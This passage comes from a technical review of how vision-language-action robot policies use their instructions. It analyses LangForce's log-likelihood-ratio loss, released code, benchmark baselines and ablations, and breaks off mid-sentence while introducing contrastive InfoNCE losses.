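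In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1% in English to between 50.8% and 65.3% in the other languages. On the Goal suite, it fell from 97.9% to between 6.4% and 15.2%, close to its score with no instruction at all. They then compared the policy's internal features under the English and translated instructions at each step. The differences were concentrated in a few steps, which came at similar points in every language.

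To find where the policies relied on language, they divided the predicted action's sensitivity to small changes in the language tokens by its sensitivity to small changes in the image tokens. Steps with a high ratio tended to be those where the translations had the largest effect. In a sample of 100 failures, 53 became irrecoverable while the robot was moving toward its target and 18 during the grasp. This timing fits the entropy argument, although the ratio does not measure PMI, since a policy can react to a word without making the correct action more likely.

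Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on Chinese instructions, using either every step of the recordings or only the half with the highest ratios. Average success was 86.8% with all steps and 85.5% with the selected half, so the other half added little. With a random half of the steps, used as a control, the average was only 44.9%. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes 0% on both Goal and Long, where the policy had scored 9.8% and 65.0% before fine-tuning, which suggests that something other than the choice of steps went wrong.

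A cleaner comparison comes from a run-time correction that moves the policy's features toward those it has under English instructions. For π0.5, correcting only the language-sensitive steps gave average success rates of 79.8% to 82.1% across the nine languages, compared with 63.5% to 67.7% for correcting the same number of random steps. Correcting every step gave 78.9% to 81.9%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the sensitive steps. All of these experiments were in simulation.

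Changing the instruction partway through an episode also tests this idea. *Heed* (2026) did this on LIBERO-Goal with GR00T N1.7, a VLA fine-tuned on that suite. When the change came after 10% of the time the first task normally takes, the policy completed only the new task in 123 of 360 episodes and only the old one in 57. It completed the new task in 60 of 1,080 episodes when the change came at 40%, and in 36 of 1,080 when it came at 70%. In 44 of these 96 successes, it finished the old task first. π0.5 completed the new task in 18 of 2,160 episodes.

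A late change is also physically harder to carry out, since the robot may have to put something down and start again from a position that no demonstration covers. Lack of skill could therefore explain some of the failures. That explanation fits less well with *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026), where the policy followed a new instruction in seven of ten trials when it came at control step 8, but past a certain point continued the old task without hesitation. *DeRail* found that OpenVLA-OFT's visual attention can also stay on the old target after the instruction changes. The instruction never changes midway through ordinary demonstrations, so neither behaviour cloning nor a PMI term averaged over the same recordings does much to train a policy to keep using it in later frames.

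## How does the LangForce method turn this quantity into a training loss?

LangForce is based on the instruction ratio, log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v), which requires estimating the instruction's probability with and without the action. Lian and colleagues get both estimates from the vision-language model inside the policy by running each example through it twice, with the inputs in a different order each time.

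They build on QwenGR00T, the policy from their pilot experiments, and train its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model (the backbone) together with its action head.

### Two orders for the same inputs

A language model represents each input token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. LangForce adds 64 "latent action query" tokens to Qwen3-VL's vocabulary that do not stand for any word. Training adjusts their starting vectors along with the rest of the network so that the queries collect the information the action head needs.

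Each token's vector picks up information from other tokens as it passes through the backbone's layers. After the final layer, LangForce gives the action head only the vectors of the 64 queries, so the instruction can influence the robot only through those queries. π0 and GR00T typically give the action head the vectors of all input tokens.

Qwen3-VL uses causal masking, which means that a token can take information from the tokens before it but never from those after it. What the queries can contain thus depends on their place in the sequence. LangForce uses two sequences:

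- **Vision-only branch, [v, queries, ℓ]:** the queries can use the image but not the instruction, which comes later. The instruction tokens can use both the image and the queries.
- **Full branch, [v, ℓ, queries]:** the queries can use the image and the instruction. The instruction tokens can use only the image.

Both branches have the same weights and the same starting vectors for the queries, so they are two passes through one network.

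At every position, the backbone also assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the instruction's tokens gives the probability of the whole instruction. In the full branch, this estimates p(ℓ|v), because the queries come after the instruction and can't affect its probability. In the vision-only branch, it estimates p(ℓ|v,q), where q is the query vectors.

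### One training step

For each recorded example, LangForce does the following:

1. Run the backbone on both sequences. From each, keep the 64 query vectors and the log probability of the instruction.
2. Give the full branch's query vectors to the action head and compute the flow-matching loss against the demonstrated actions. Call this L_main. Its gradient trains both the head and the backbone.
3. Give the vision-only branch's query vectors to the same action head and compute the same kind of loss, L_prior. Block its gradient at the query vectors, so that it trains only the head.
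4. Subtract one log probability from the other to get the log-likelihood ratio:

L_LLR = log p(ℓ|v,q) − sg[log p(ℓ|v)].

The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training treats the second part as a constant. The total loss is

L_total = (1−λ)·L_main + λ·L_prior − β·L_LLR,

with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The ratio has a minus sign because training minimises the total and should make the ratio larger.

Lian and colleagues block the gradient from L_prior to the backbone because it would teach the backbone to choose actions from the image alone, which is the shortcut they want to remove. They also block the gradient through the second log probability because training could otherwise increase the ratio by lowering p(ℓ|v), which would damage the model's language ability. The table shows what each part of the loss can change.

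| Part of the loss | Weight | Trains backbone and queries | Trains action head | Uses demonstrated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action loss, full branch | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Action loss, vision-only branch | 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| Log probability of instruction, vision-only branch | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| Log probability of instruction, full branch | 0.1 | no | no | no |

At run time, the robot uses only the full branch. The image, instruction and queries pass through the backbone once, and the head turns the 64 query vectors into actions. The second branch therefore adds computation only during training, when the backbone has to process every example twice.

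### The action is missing from the ratio

LangForce uses the vision-only query vectors in place of the action in the instruction ratio. Lian and colleagues argue that because the queries encode action information, the branch approximates the probability of the instruction given the image and the action a vision-only policy would take.

This substitution changes what the ratio measures. In the vision-only branch, the queries come before the instruction, and the demonstrated action is not an input to the backbone at all. The network computes the query vectors from the image and its own weights. Anyone with the image and the network could do the same calculation, so the vectors cannot add any information about the instruction that the image lacks. With exact probabilities,

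p(ℓ|v,q) = p(ℓ|v),

and the ratio is zero for every example. This is an inference from the published equations, which Lian and colleagues do not draw themselves.

In the example of the table with a cup and a bowl, requested equally often, every reach by the obedient expert has a PMI of 0.693 nats. Before the arm moves, the image and the vision-only query vectors are the same for both requests, so the best estimate of the probability of "bowl" is 0.5 with or without the vectors. An action from a vision-only policy would not improve the estimate, because the policy would reach for one object or the other regardless of the request. Later in the episode, the image shows the arm heading for the bowl, which reveals the request. Both probabilities then rise to 1, and the log of their ratio is still zero.

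The earlier limit on PMI applied to scenes with only one instruction. This problem also affects scenes like those in LIBERO-Goal, where the demonstrated actions carry information about the instruction.

The log ratio reported during training may still be well above zero. Gradients flow only through the p(ℓ|v,q) term, so training can improve that estimate while the estimate of p(ℓ|v) stays poor. Suppose the full branch gives "pick up the bowl" a probability of 0.001 because it has never learned which sentences people use at this table, and training raises p(ℓ|v,q) to the ideal 0.5. The log ratio is then log 500, or about 6.2 nats, even though the queries contain no information about which object the person wants.

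Because the second part is constant, the gradient of L_LLR is the gradient of log p(ℓ|v,q). L_LLR is therefore an ordinary next-token loss that trains the backbone to predict the instruction from the image, with 64 extra tokens between them. This fits poorly with the reason for blocking the gradient of L_prior, which is to keep the backbone from learning to predict the action from the image alone. In a dataset with one task per scene, the backbone can make either prediction by recognising the scene.

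### The two action losses do not supply it either

In a plain-language summary for the conference, Lian and colleagues describe LangForce as comparing what the robot would infer from the image with what it should do once it also considers the instruction. The action form of PMI measures this difference, and a loss based on it would reward the full branch for predicting the demonstrated action better than the vision-only branch does. LangForce instead adds the two branches' action losses, so training tries to reduce both without rewarding a difference between them.

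With a sufficiently flexible network, all the terms can reach their best values at once. L_main is lowest when the policy matches the demonstrations given the image and instruction. L_prior is lowest when the head matches them as closely as the vision-only queries allow, and L_LLR is highest when the vision-only branch predicts instructions as well as the image allows. Since behaviour cloning also minimises L_main, the ideal LangForce policy is the same as the ideal behaviour-cloning policy. This, too, is an inference from the equations. Any benefit has to come from how the extra terms affect a real network.

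The ratio has no obvious fix that takes little computation. Query vectors from the full branch would not work, because they are computed with the instruction as input and could contain a copy of it. Putting the demonstrated action before the instruction in the sequence would give a proper estimate of p(ℓ|a,v), but the reward would still affect the policy only through shared weights. Using the policy's own action would avoid that problem, but training would then require running the head's denoising steps and passing gradients back through them.

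### What the extra terms might do

Lian and colleagues say that L_LLR forces the query vectors to carry information that explains the instruction. That information cannot go beyond what the image contains, but a weaker version of the claim could be true. The two branches share their weights, so a gradient that changes the queries in one branch also changes them in the other. Predicting "put the bowl on the stove" from an image requires the queries to identify the bowl, the stove and perhaps the direction in which the arm is moving. A robot needs the same information to carry out the instruction. If training leads the queries to represent objects in a form that matches the words for them, the full branch might more easily connect an instruction to the right object.

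This would be a benefit, and Lian and colleagues report higher success on SimplerEnv with the term than without it (the next section weighs those results). But the same gradient could also do harm. A network can often predict the training instruction by recognising the kitchen, without locating the bowl, and the term then strengthens the association between a scene and its usual task. The equations do not determine which effect is larger, but it probably depends on how varied the scenes are.

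L_prior trains a vision-only branch that is only partly separate from the full branch, because both use the same action head, which also runs when the robot is working. The vision-only branch is supposed to learn the dataset's biases so that the full branch can focus on language. With λ = 0.3, however, nearly a third of the weight on the action losses goes to training the shared head to act on features that contain no instruction. Blocking the gradient prevents this training from changing the backbone, but it still changes the head.

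L_prior might instead help as a general form of regularisation. Because the head has to produce sensible movements from two kinds of query vectors, it could become less sensitive to small changes in either kind. That could improve success on SimplerEnv's unfamiliar-looking scenes without making the robot follow instructions any better.

### Does LangForce preserve language ability?

Training a vision-language model to control a robot often damages its ability to hold a conversation. Lian and colleagues illustrate this with a calculus problem. The trained QwenGR00T began with a reasonable remark about differentiating the terms but then produced repetitive nonsense. LangForce solved the problem, as the original Qwen3-VL had.

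The LangForce paper attributes the difference to how the policy uses its instructions. It argues that when the policy can choose actions from the scene alone, the instruction tokens become redundant, so training does little to maintain the weights that process language, and these weights drift. LangForce is supposed to prevent this by making the policy's actions depend on the instruction.

QwenGR00T's robot training consists entirely of predicting actions, whereas L_LLR also trains the backbone to predict text. A simpler possible explanation is that this continued training is enough to preserve the model's ability to generate text, whether or not the policy relies more on its instructions.

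Lian and colleagues test something close to this by adding a loss for p(ℓ|v) to QwenGR00T, which trains it to predict the instruction from the image. The resulting model produced fluent sentences that had little to do with the question. When asked about LLMs, it output a command to pick up some broccoli and put it beside a brush. When asked about VLAs, it output "VLA is a blue cloth". LangForce correctly described LLMs as large language models. For "VLA" it listed several meanings, beginning with the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico that it wrongly placed in Spain. Lian and colleagues conclude that plain instruction prediction preserves only surface fluency and can strengthen the shortcut, while their own term ties language to distinctions that matter for action.

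These replies are the best evidence that LangForce does more than train the model to predict instructions. They are also puzzling, because the gradient of L_LLR trains the backbone to predict the same training instructions from the same images, so one would expect it to push the model toward talking about broccoli too. Other differences between the two models could explain the result. The comparison model was a QwenGR00T without LangForce's queries or second action loss, and the text loss may have differed in strength in practice. A closer comparison would keep everything in LangForce but prevent the instruction tokens in the vision-only branch from using the queries. If that model conversed equally well, the information in the queries could not be the reason.

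Lian and colleagues also limit the claim to text-only conversations and say that the model's ability to discuss images may still decline, because the layers that process images adapt to robot control. On the trained model's release page, however, they state more broadly that LangForce prevents the forgetting of "general multimodal reasoning capabilities". The abilities that involve images matter most for a robot, because its policy needs to connect words such as "left cup" with a particular part of the picture. Being able to solve a calculus problem is little evidence that it can do this.

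### What the entropy figures measure

Lian and colleagues also support their explanation with the LIBERO-Goal measurement, where the loss was 8.51 nats per token for the baseline, QwenGR00T, and 9.47 for LangForce. They interpret the baseline's lower loss as a sign that it is overconfident about which objects the instruction will name.

The average loss of a predictor is the true entropy plus a penalty for errors in its probabilities:

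average loss = H(ℓ|v) + prediction error.

The LIBERO-Goal instruction "Put the bowl on the stove" has six words. If each word is one token, a loss of 9.47 nats per token adds up to 56.8 nats for the sentence. The choice among the benchmark's ten instructions accounts for at most 2.3 nats, so at least 54.5 nats are prediction error. The baseline's total is 51.1 nats, of which at least 48.8 are prediction error.

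Lian and colleagues argue that the uncertainty comes mainly from the nouns, because the sentences in this suite have such a repetitive structure, but the high loss must also include a failure to predict words that hardly vary between tasks. If LangForce predicted "put", "the", "on" and "the" perfectly, "bowl" and "stove" would each need a loss of 28.4 nats. A random guess from Qwen's vocabulary of more than 151,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.9 nats, so the model would have to assign each correct noun a probability over ten million times lower than a random guess would. Even if both nouns had the same loss as a random guess, the other four words would still average about 8.2 nats each.

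Overconfidence would raise the loss, so the lower figure for QwenGR00T can't by itself be a sign of overconfidence. Suppose all ten instructions are equally likely, and a model gives one of them a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The model is wrong nine times out of ten, so its average loss is about 6.1 nats per sentence, compared with 2.3 for a model that spreads its probability evenly across all ten.

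One could measure overconfidence by taking the first frame of each episode and calculating the model's probabilities for the ten actual instructions, rescaled to add up to 1. A well-calibrated model would spread its probability almost evenly, with an entropy close to 2.3 nats, while an overconfident model would put most of it on one or two instructions. Later frames would need separate treatment, since the arm's position may justify confidence.

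The measurement also conflicts with the rationale for the stopped gradient. Lian and colleagues describe a lower p(ℓ|v) as damage to the model's language capabilities, which stopping the gradient should prevent. But a higher average loss means that LangForce gives the correct instructions lower probabilities. L_LLR trains the backbone on a very similar prediction, with the queries added, so one would expect it to reduce this loss if it had any effect on it. Perhaps the backbone learned to predict the instruction only when the queries come first. Or perhaps L_LLR had very little influence during training, which the code makes more plausible.

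### What the released code shows

The LangForce experiments used starVLA, an open-source framework that has included the method since 10 February 2026. Yu and Ye (2025) implement the method for starVLA in *LangForce.py*, and a copy of the file is publicly available on Hugging Face.

The file confirms the main inferences from the equations. The demonstrated actions enter the calculation only after the code has computed the ratio. The code stops the gradient of the full branch's log probability, so L_LLR trains only the prediction in the vision-only branch. By default, it also blocks the gradient from L_prior to the backbone, and the default weights are 0.1 and 0.3, as in the paper. (The default number of queries is 32 instead of 64.)

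It also shows that L_LLR affects the queries less directly than the notation suggests. The action head receives the query vectors from the backbone's final layer, but the instruction tokens use the queries' vectors from earlier layers. The model uses only the last query's final vector to predict the instruction, because it predicts the first word from that vector. L_LLR can still change the other final vectors through the layers below them and the weights they share.

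The implementation by Yu and Ye includes three details that the published equations do not. It averages the ratio over the tokens of an instruction, where PMI would add them up. It counts at most 16 tokens per instruction, choosing those that are hardest to predict from the image, although a short command such as "put the bowl on the stove" has fewer than that and counts in full. And it multiplies the ratio by a "shortcut gate", a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how predictable the instruction is:

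gate = sigmoid((0.7·m − n)/0.5).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps large negative numbers to almost 0. n is the average loss per token for predicting this instruction from the image, and m is a running average of n over the training examples. The gate is close to 1 when the instruction is much easier to predict than usual and close to 0 when it is harder, presumably so that the term applies mainly where the task can be guessed from the scene.

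For a typical example, n equals m and the gate is sigmoid(−0.6·m), which shrinks quickly as the model gets worse at predicting instructions. The gate is 0.35 at an average loss of 1 nat per token and 0.08 at 4 nats. At 9.47 nats, the figure for LangForce on LIBERO-Goal, it is 0.003, which would reduce the weight of L_LLR from 0.1 to about 0.0003. Most examples in that suite would have similarly small gates, because an example's loss must fall to 6.6 nats for its gate to reach one half, and the standard deviation of the loss across examples is just 0.54.

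If training losses were close to this level, the gate almost completely disabled the term. That would explain why a loss for predicting instructions did not make LangForce better at predicting them. But the figure comes from a finished model on one suite, and the gate may have let much more of the term through early in training, before the backbone's predictions got worse.

It is also unclear whether the published results used the gate. The training script that Lian and colleagues released selects a version called LangForceV5. The file by Yu and Ye has the same label, and the gate is on by default there. But the script runs for up to 100,000 steps on a data mixture named "bridge", while Lian and colleagues describe training for 50,000 steps on BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The script may therefore differ in other ways from the one that produced the reported scores.

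The paper's revisions do not resolve the matter. An earlier version had the entropy measurement in its main text, and the ICML version moves it to an appendix with the same numbers and interpretation. The ICML derivation still treats the vision-only queries as a substitute for the action. The conference's page for the paper has no referee reports, so it does not show whether reviewers raised the point. Recording the gate and the two log probabilities throughout a training run would show how strongly L_LLR acted on the network, and therefore how to interpret the effect of β on a robot's success rate.

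## How much does LangForce raise success, and which part of it does the work?

In tests by Lian and colleagues, LangForce scored higher than a baseline on all three simulated benchmarks and both real-robot tasks. The baseline in simulation is QwenGR00T, which has no query tokens, second branch or ratio term. Success rates below are in percent, and gaps between them are in percentage points.

| Test | Trials per policy | Baseline | LangForce | Gap | Standard error of gap |
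|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 1,920 (baseline: probably 96) | 55.2 | 66.5 | 11.3 | 4.7 |
| RoboCasa | 1,200 | 47.8 | 52.6 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 500 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Red block, real arm | 30 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 9.5 |
| Vegetables, real arm | 120 | 59.2 | 80.8 | 21.7 | 5.7 |

All five gaps exceed two standard errors, which would happen only about 5% of the time for any one gap if the two policies were equally good. But the standard errors are calculated from the trial counts, so they cover only chance variation between test episodes. They leave out the variation from retraining the same network with a different random seed, and Lian and colleagues describe no repeated training runs. The calculation also assumes that the baseline is fair, which is doubtful for the largest simulated gain.

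### What the 480 trials count

For SimplerEnv, Lian and colleagues trained LangForce on BridgeData V2 and Fractal for 50,000 steps. They report averages over "480 independent trials", which must mean 480 for each of the four tasks, because a total of 480 would leave 120 per task and one of the reported scores rules that out. In one ablation (a test with part of the method removed), the policy stacked the cubes in 26.0% of trials, which fits 125 successes out of 480 but no whole number out of 120. With 480 trials per task, the standard error of a four-task average is about 1.0 point, and that of the difference between two such averages is about 1.4 points.

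The baseline seems to have had far fewer trials. Its scores on the four tasks are 87.5%, 50.0%, 29.2% and 54.2%, which match 21, 12, 7 and 13 successes out of 24. If each task had 480 trials, all four scores would be multiples of 1/24 by chance only about once in 160,000 times. With 24 trials per task, the baseline's average has a standard error of 4.6 points, which accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the 11.3-point gap.

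Lian and colleagues probably did not run this baseline themselves as a control. They say that all their baseline figures come from the original papers or other peer-reviewed publications, and an early version of their paper credits the 55.2% to the developers of the starVLA framework.

### A much stronger baseline

*StarVLA* (2026), the report that the LangForce paper cites for its baseline, now gives a higher figure of 65.3% for the same architecture, with the same Qwen3-VL backbone and the same two datasets. Its developers ran the whole evaluation five times and averaged the results because SimplerEnv scores vary noticeably between runs. LangForce gains 1.2 points over this baseline, less than one standard error even if both averages are equally precise.

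| Policy | Spoon on towel | Carrot on plate | Stack cubes | Eggplant in basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T, as quoted by Lian and colleagues | 87.5 | 50.0 | 29.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| QwenGR00T, from *StarVLA* | 83.0 | 59.4 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 65.3 |
| LangForce | 89.6 | 63.8 | 33.3 | 79.2 | 66.5 |

LangForce's largest gain over the weaker baseline is 25 points on the eggplant task, but the stronger baseline never failed that task. LangForce clearly outperforms both baselines only in stacking cubes.

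The two training runs were similar in size. The stronger baseline trained on about 5.1 million examples (20,000 steps of 256) and LangForce on about 6.4 million (50,000 steps of 128). However, the baseline's run was set to last up to 100,000 steps, with a copy of the model saved every 10,000. If its developers picked the copy that did best on SimplerEnv, as they did for its LIBERO scores, then 65.3% somewhat overstates the baseline's performance.

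Other scores from the same framework vary just as widely. StarVLA's *Model Zoo*, a list of downloadable models, gives 42.7% for a policy with the same backbone and datasets but a simpler action head that predicts actions directly. *StarVLA* reports 64.6% with this head. *StarVLA-α* (2026), which presents a deliberately plain VLA, also reports 64.6%. In a separate study that *StarVLA* summarises, a policy trained only on robot actions scored 54.7%, close to the baseline that Lian and colleagues quote. So 55.2% is believable for a policy of this kind, but ordinary differences in training or the choice of saved model can apparently shift the score by ten points or more. Only training both methods side by side with several seeds each would show how much of the gap LangForce accounts for.

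The training data may also differ. StarVLA lists two QwenGR00T policies with a smaller backbone, one trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal (63.6%) and one on BridgeData V2 alone (71.4%). SimplerEnv's four tasks use the WidowX arm from BridgeData V2, so leaving out Fractal, which uses a different robot, could well help. The "bridge" setting in LangForce's training script may indicate that the published model trained only on BridgeData V2. If so, some of its gain could come from leaving out Fractal.

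Comparisons with other companies' models also depend on which paper's figures are used. Lian and colleagues quote 57.1% on SimplerEnv for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, below LangForce's 66.5%. *StarVLA* reports 46.9% for π0.5 and 67.8% for GR00T N1.6, which would put GR00T N1.6 slightly ahead of LangForce.

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the gain, which is 11.3 points in the abstract but 8.8 in the list of contributions. An early version reports a success rate for the full method of 66.5% in the main results but 63.5% in the ablation table. The lower rate would make the gain 8.3 points, so it doesn't explain the 8.8 either. The conference version uses 66.5% throughout its ablations.

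### Dividing up the SimplerEnv gain

The ablations avoid most of the trouble with the baseline, because they compare versions of LangForce that Lian and colleagues trained themselves. Adding the 64 query tokens to QwenGR00T gave 57.5% success. Adding the second branch and its action loss, with the ratio's weight β set to 0, raised this to 61.3%, and including the ratio at β = 0.1 raised it to 66.5%. Added in that order, the queries contribute 2.3 points, the second branch and its loss 3.8, and the ratio 5.2.

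The first of these steps is well within sampling error, because the 55.2% it starts from is imprecise. The step also depends on the number of queries. With 16 queries the policy scored 49.7%, below the baseline, and with 32 it scored 56.2%. Increasing the number from 64 to 128 made no difference.

Another ablation sets λ, the weight of the vision-only branch's action loss, to 0 but keeps the ratio. With this ablation included, the four policies below show the effect of each term with and without the other. All four have 64 queries.

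| | Without vision-only action loss (λ = 0) | With it (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ratio (β = 0) | 57.5 | 61.3 |
| With ratio (β = 0.1) | 63.3 | 66.5 |

The ratio adds 5.8 points in the first column and 5.2 in the second. The vision-only action loss adds 3.8 points in the first row and 3.2 in the second. The two effects are therefore nearly additive, and the ratio's is larger. The scores don't show whether the vision-only action loss helps by absorbing the dataset's biases or by making the shared action head more robust.

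All these differences are more than twice the sampling standard error of 1.4 points. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because the only clue is that the full method has two published scores, 66.5% and 63.5%, which differ by more than sampling error would easily explain. The method may have changed between them, but if it didn't and the scores come from separate training runs, success varies by roughly two points from run to run, on top of the sampling error. The standard error of a difference between two versions would then be about 3.2 points rather than 1.4. A single 5.2-point gain would not be convincing, but the ratio term produced a similar gain in two separate pairs of policies, and the average gain of 5.5 points would have a standard error of about 2.2. The ratio term probably raises success on SimplerEnv, while the evidence for the vision-only action loss is weaker.

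### The control for predicting instructions

When Lian and colleagues added an ordinary instruction-prediction loss to QwenGR00T, the policy scored 56.9%, only 1.7 points above the baseline. The ratio's gradient also trains the backbone to predict instructions, so one might have expected the ordinary loss to help about as much as the ratio.

This shows that predicting instructions adds little to plain QwenGR00T, but it leaves open what the same loss would do in a policy that already has LangForce's queries and second branch, where the comparison would be with 61.3%. The control scored higher than QwenGR00T with the carrot (61.6% against 50.0%) and the eggplant (69.7% against 54.2%) but lower at stacking cubes (16.6% against 29.2%). With about 24 baseline trials per task, however, each difference has a standard error of roughly ten points.

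### How much weight the ratio can take

Any extra term competes with imitation for control of the network's weights. Lian and colleagues varied β while keeping λ at 0.3.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 80.8 | 89.6 | 82.5 | 73.8 |
| Carrot on plate | 61.0 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 58.3 |
| Stack cubes | 30.8 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| Eggplant in basket | 72.5 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 85.2 |
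| Average | 61.3 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.6 |

The averages at β = 0.1 and 0.2 are within sampling error of each other, and both are well above the average without the ratio. The benefit disappears at 0.3. One plausible explanation is that a small weight helps the backbone learn to connect words with objects, while a larger one interferes with learning the demonstrated movements. Success with the spoon fell by nearly 16 points between β = 0.1 and 0.3, which fits this explanation, but success with the eggplant rose by 6.

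Yu and Ye's code includes a "shortcut gate", which multiplies the ratio by a number that can be close to zero. If the gate had almost switched off the ratio in these experiments, the four columns of the table would be four training runs of nearly the same method, and retraining alone would have to explain a spread of more than five points. If retraining has a smaller effect than that, the ratio must have been active for at least part of training.

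Changing λ at β = 0.1 mattered less. Average success was 63.3% at λ = 0, 64.8% at 0.1, 66.5% at 0.3 and 64.1% at 0.5. The reported 66.5% is the best of seven combinations of λ and β, all scored on the benchmark used for the headline result. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good a method is. The four best combinations average 65.2%, which is almost exactly the stronger baseline's score and probably a fairer estimate of what LangForce achieves with reasonable settings.

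None of these results directly shows that the policy follows its instructions more closely, because SimplerEnv tests only the usual task in each scene. The success rate can rise because the policy grasps carrots more reliably, even if the word "carrot" has no more influence on its actions than before.

### RoboCasa gains are not where language seemed to matter

Lian and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of the 24 RoboCasa tasks. LangForce succeeded in 52.6% of trials, 4.8 percentage points more than QwenGR00T. They report substantial gains in tasks "where the vision-only policy falters", such as moving an object from a placemat to a bowl. LangForce succeeded in 62% of those trials, QwenGR00T in 44% and the vision-only policy in 32%.

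An early version of the paper, where LangForce averaged 50.4%, made the same point with a different task, moving an object from a placemat to a plate. LangForce scored 70% on that task in the early version and 52% in the conference version, while its score on the bowl task rose from 42% to 62%. The standard error of a score from 50 trials is about seven points, so a few of the 24 tasks are likely to show striking results by chance, and they may be different tasks each time. Averages over groups of similar tasks are more reliable.

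| Task group | Tasks | Vision-only policy | QwenGR00T | LangForce | LangForce's gain over QwenGR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away and close the door or drawer | 6 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 | 5.4 |
| From cutting board | 5 | 45.2 | 52.8 | 53.2 | 0.4 |
| From placemat | 4 | 32.5 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 10.0 |
| From tray | 5 | 44.8 | 39.2 | 47.2 | 8.0 |
| From plate | 4 | 42.0 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 0.0 |

LangForce gained almost nothing in the plate and cutting-board groups, where the vision-only policy trailed QwenGR00T most, by 16.5 and 7.6 points. One might expect its largest gains there if it worked by making better use of language. In two of the three groups where LangForce did improve, the vision-only policy was already ahead of QwenGR00T. Each group's gain has a standard error of between four and five points, so this pattern is only suggestive. QwenGR00T may also already use language well in the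 groups where LangForce gains almost nothing. Either way, better manipulation explains the results at least as well as better instruction following does.

The RoboCasa baseline is also uncertain. *StarVLA* gives 47.8% for QwenGR00T in its main RoboCasa results but 52.8% in a later comparison, and the higher figure would erase LangForce's lead. That figure may be a mistake, because all three architectures that appear in both places score exactly 5.0 points higher in the later comparison, and the surrounding text still uses one of the lower figures.

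### LIBERO-Goal leaves little room to improve

LIBERO-Goal requires the policy to read its instruction. LangForce succeeded in 99.4% of 500 trials and QwenGR00T in 97.4% of 500, a difference of 3 failures versus 13. Lian and colleagues take this as confirmation that their method reduces the scene shortcut.

But a policy that relied on the scene alone would score around 10% here, so the baseline must already be following nearly all its instructions. The success rate doesn't show how many of its 13 failures were wrong choices of task and how many were dropped bowls or missed grasps. LangForce also improved on the suites where each scene has one task, by 1.4 points on Spatial, 0.8 on Object and 3.2 on Long. The largest gain was on Long, where the vision-only policy had reached 86%. A general improvement in manipulation would explain gains on all four suites more simply than better use of language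 would.

A stronger baseline exists here too. In the later comparison in *StarVLA*, QwenGR00T scores 98.4% on Goal and 95.3% on Long, against 99.4% and 95.2% for LangForce. LangForce's remaining lead on Goal is five episodes out of 500. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the policy can follow an instruction that nobody demonstrated in the scene.

### Coloured blocks and vegetables on a real arm

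The real-robot tests come closest to answering that question. Lian and colleagues used a Franka Research 3 arm and first trained their model on 254,786 episodes from existing robot datasets. They then collected 100 demonstrations each of picking up green, blue and yellow blocks and putting them in a box. Several colours were on the table at once, so the policy needed the instruction to know which block to take. During testing they also added distractors, such as wrenches and small cabinets.

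Trials with a red block tested whether the policy could follow a request for a colour absent from the demonstrations. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, the baseline in 2 and π0.5 in 7. If LangForce and the baseline were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. LangForce's two-trial lead over π0.5 could easily be due to chance.

A trial counts as a success only if the robot chooses the red block, picks it up and places it. If all four colours were on the table, a robot choosing at random would choose red in seven or eight of 30 trials, so nine successes are not strong evidence that LangForce connected the word "red" to the colour. The baseline's two successes would be fewer than random choice produces, which would make sense if it was biased towards the colours in the block demonstrations. LangForce may have reduced that bias without learning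 to identify red reliably. Recording which block the gripper touched first would separate choosing the block from handling it, as Fang and colleagues did with their grounding rate. Red was also missing only from the block demonstrations, since the earlier robot datasets almost certainly contain red objects.

In the vegetable task, the instruction names a vegetable for the robot to put in a brown basket. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71. This gap is nearly four standard errors, which makes it statistically the clearest of the five. The instruction also specifies the target, so the result is better evidence for LangForce than the larger and more prominent SimplerEnv experiment. But it compares one trained policy with another, and the totals don't show how many of the baseline's 49 failures involved the wrong vegetable rather than a failed grasp of the right one.

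## How do losses that contrast right and wrong instructions work?

A contrastive loss trains a network to tell the true instruction from wrong ones, called negatives, which behaviour cloning and LangForce don't use. The most common version is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 to learn representations. It estimates mutual information without using action probabilities, so it suits flow-matching policies, whose action probabilities are hard to compute.

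### Picking the true instruction out of N

InfoNCE trains a scorer, a network f(v,a,ℓ) that outputs one number for how well an instruction fits a recorded scene and action. For each recording, training does the following:

1. Put the true instruction in a list with N − 1 negatives.
2. Score all N instructions.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all N exponentials.
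4. Take minus the log of the true instruction's probability as the loss.

Suppose N = 4, the true instruction scores 2, and the negatives score 0, 0 and −1. The true instruction then has a probability of 0.757, and the loss is 0.278. If the scorer rated all four equally, the loss would be log 4 = 1.386.

The best possible scorer follows from a short calculation, which Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, carry out for a loss that contrasts objects. Let q(ℓ) be the distribution that supplies the negatives. If candidate i is the true instruction, the probability of the whole list is p(ℓᵢ|v,a) multiplied by q(ℓⱼ) for every other candidate j. Dividing by the product of q over all N candidates, which is the same whichever one is true, leaves p(ℓᵢ|v,a)/q(ℓᵢ). The probability that candidate i is the true one is therefore

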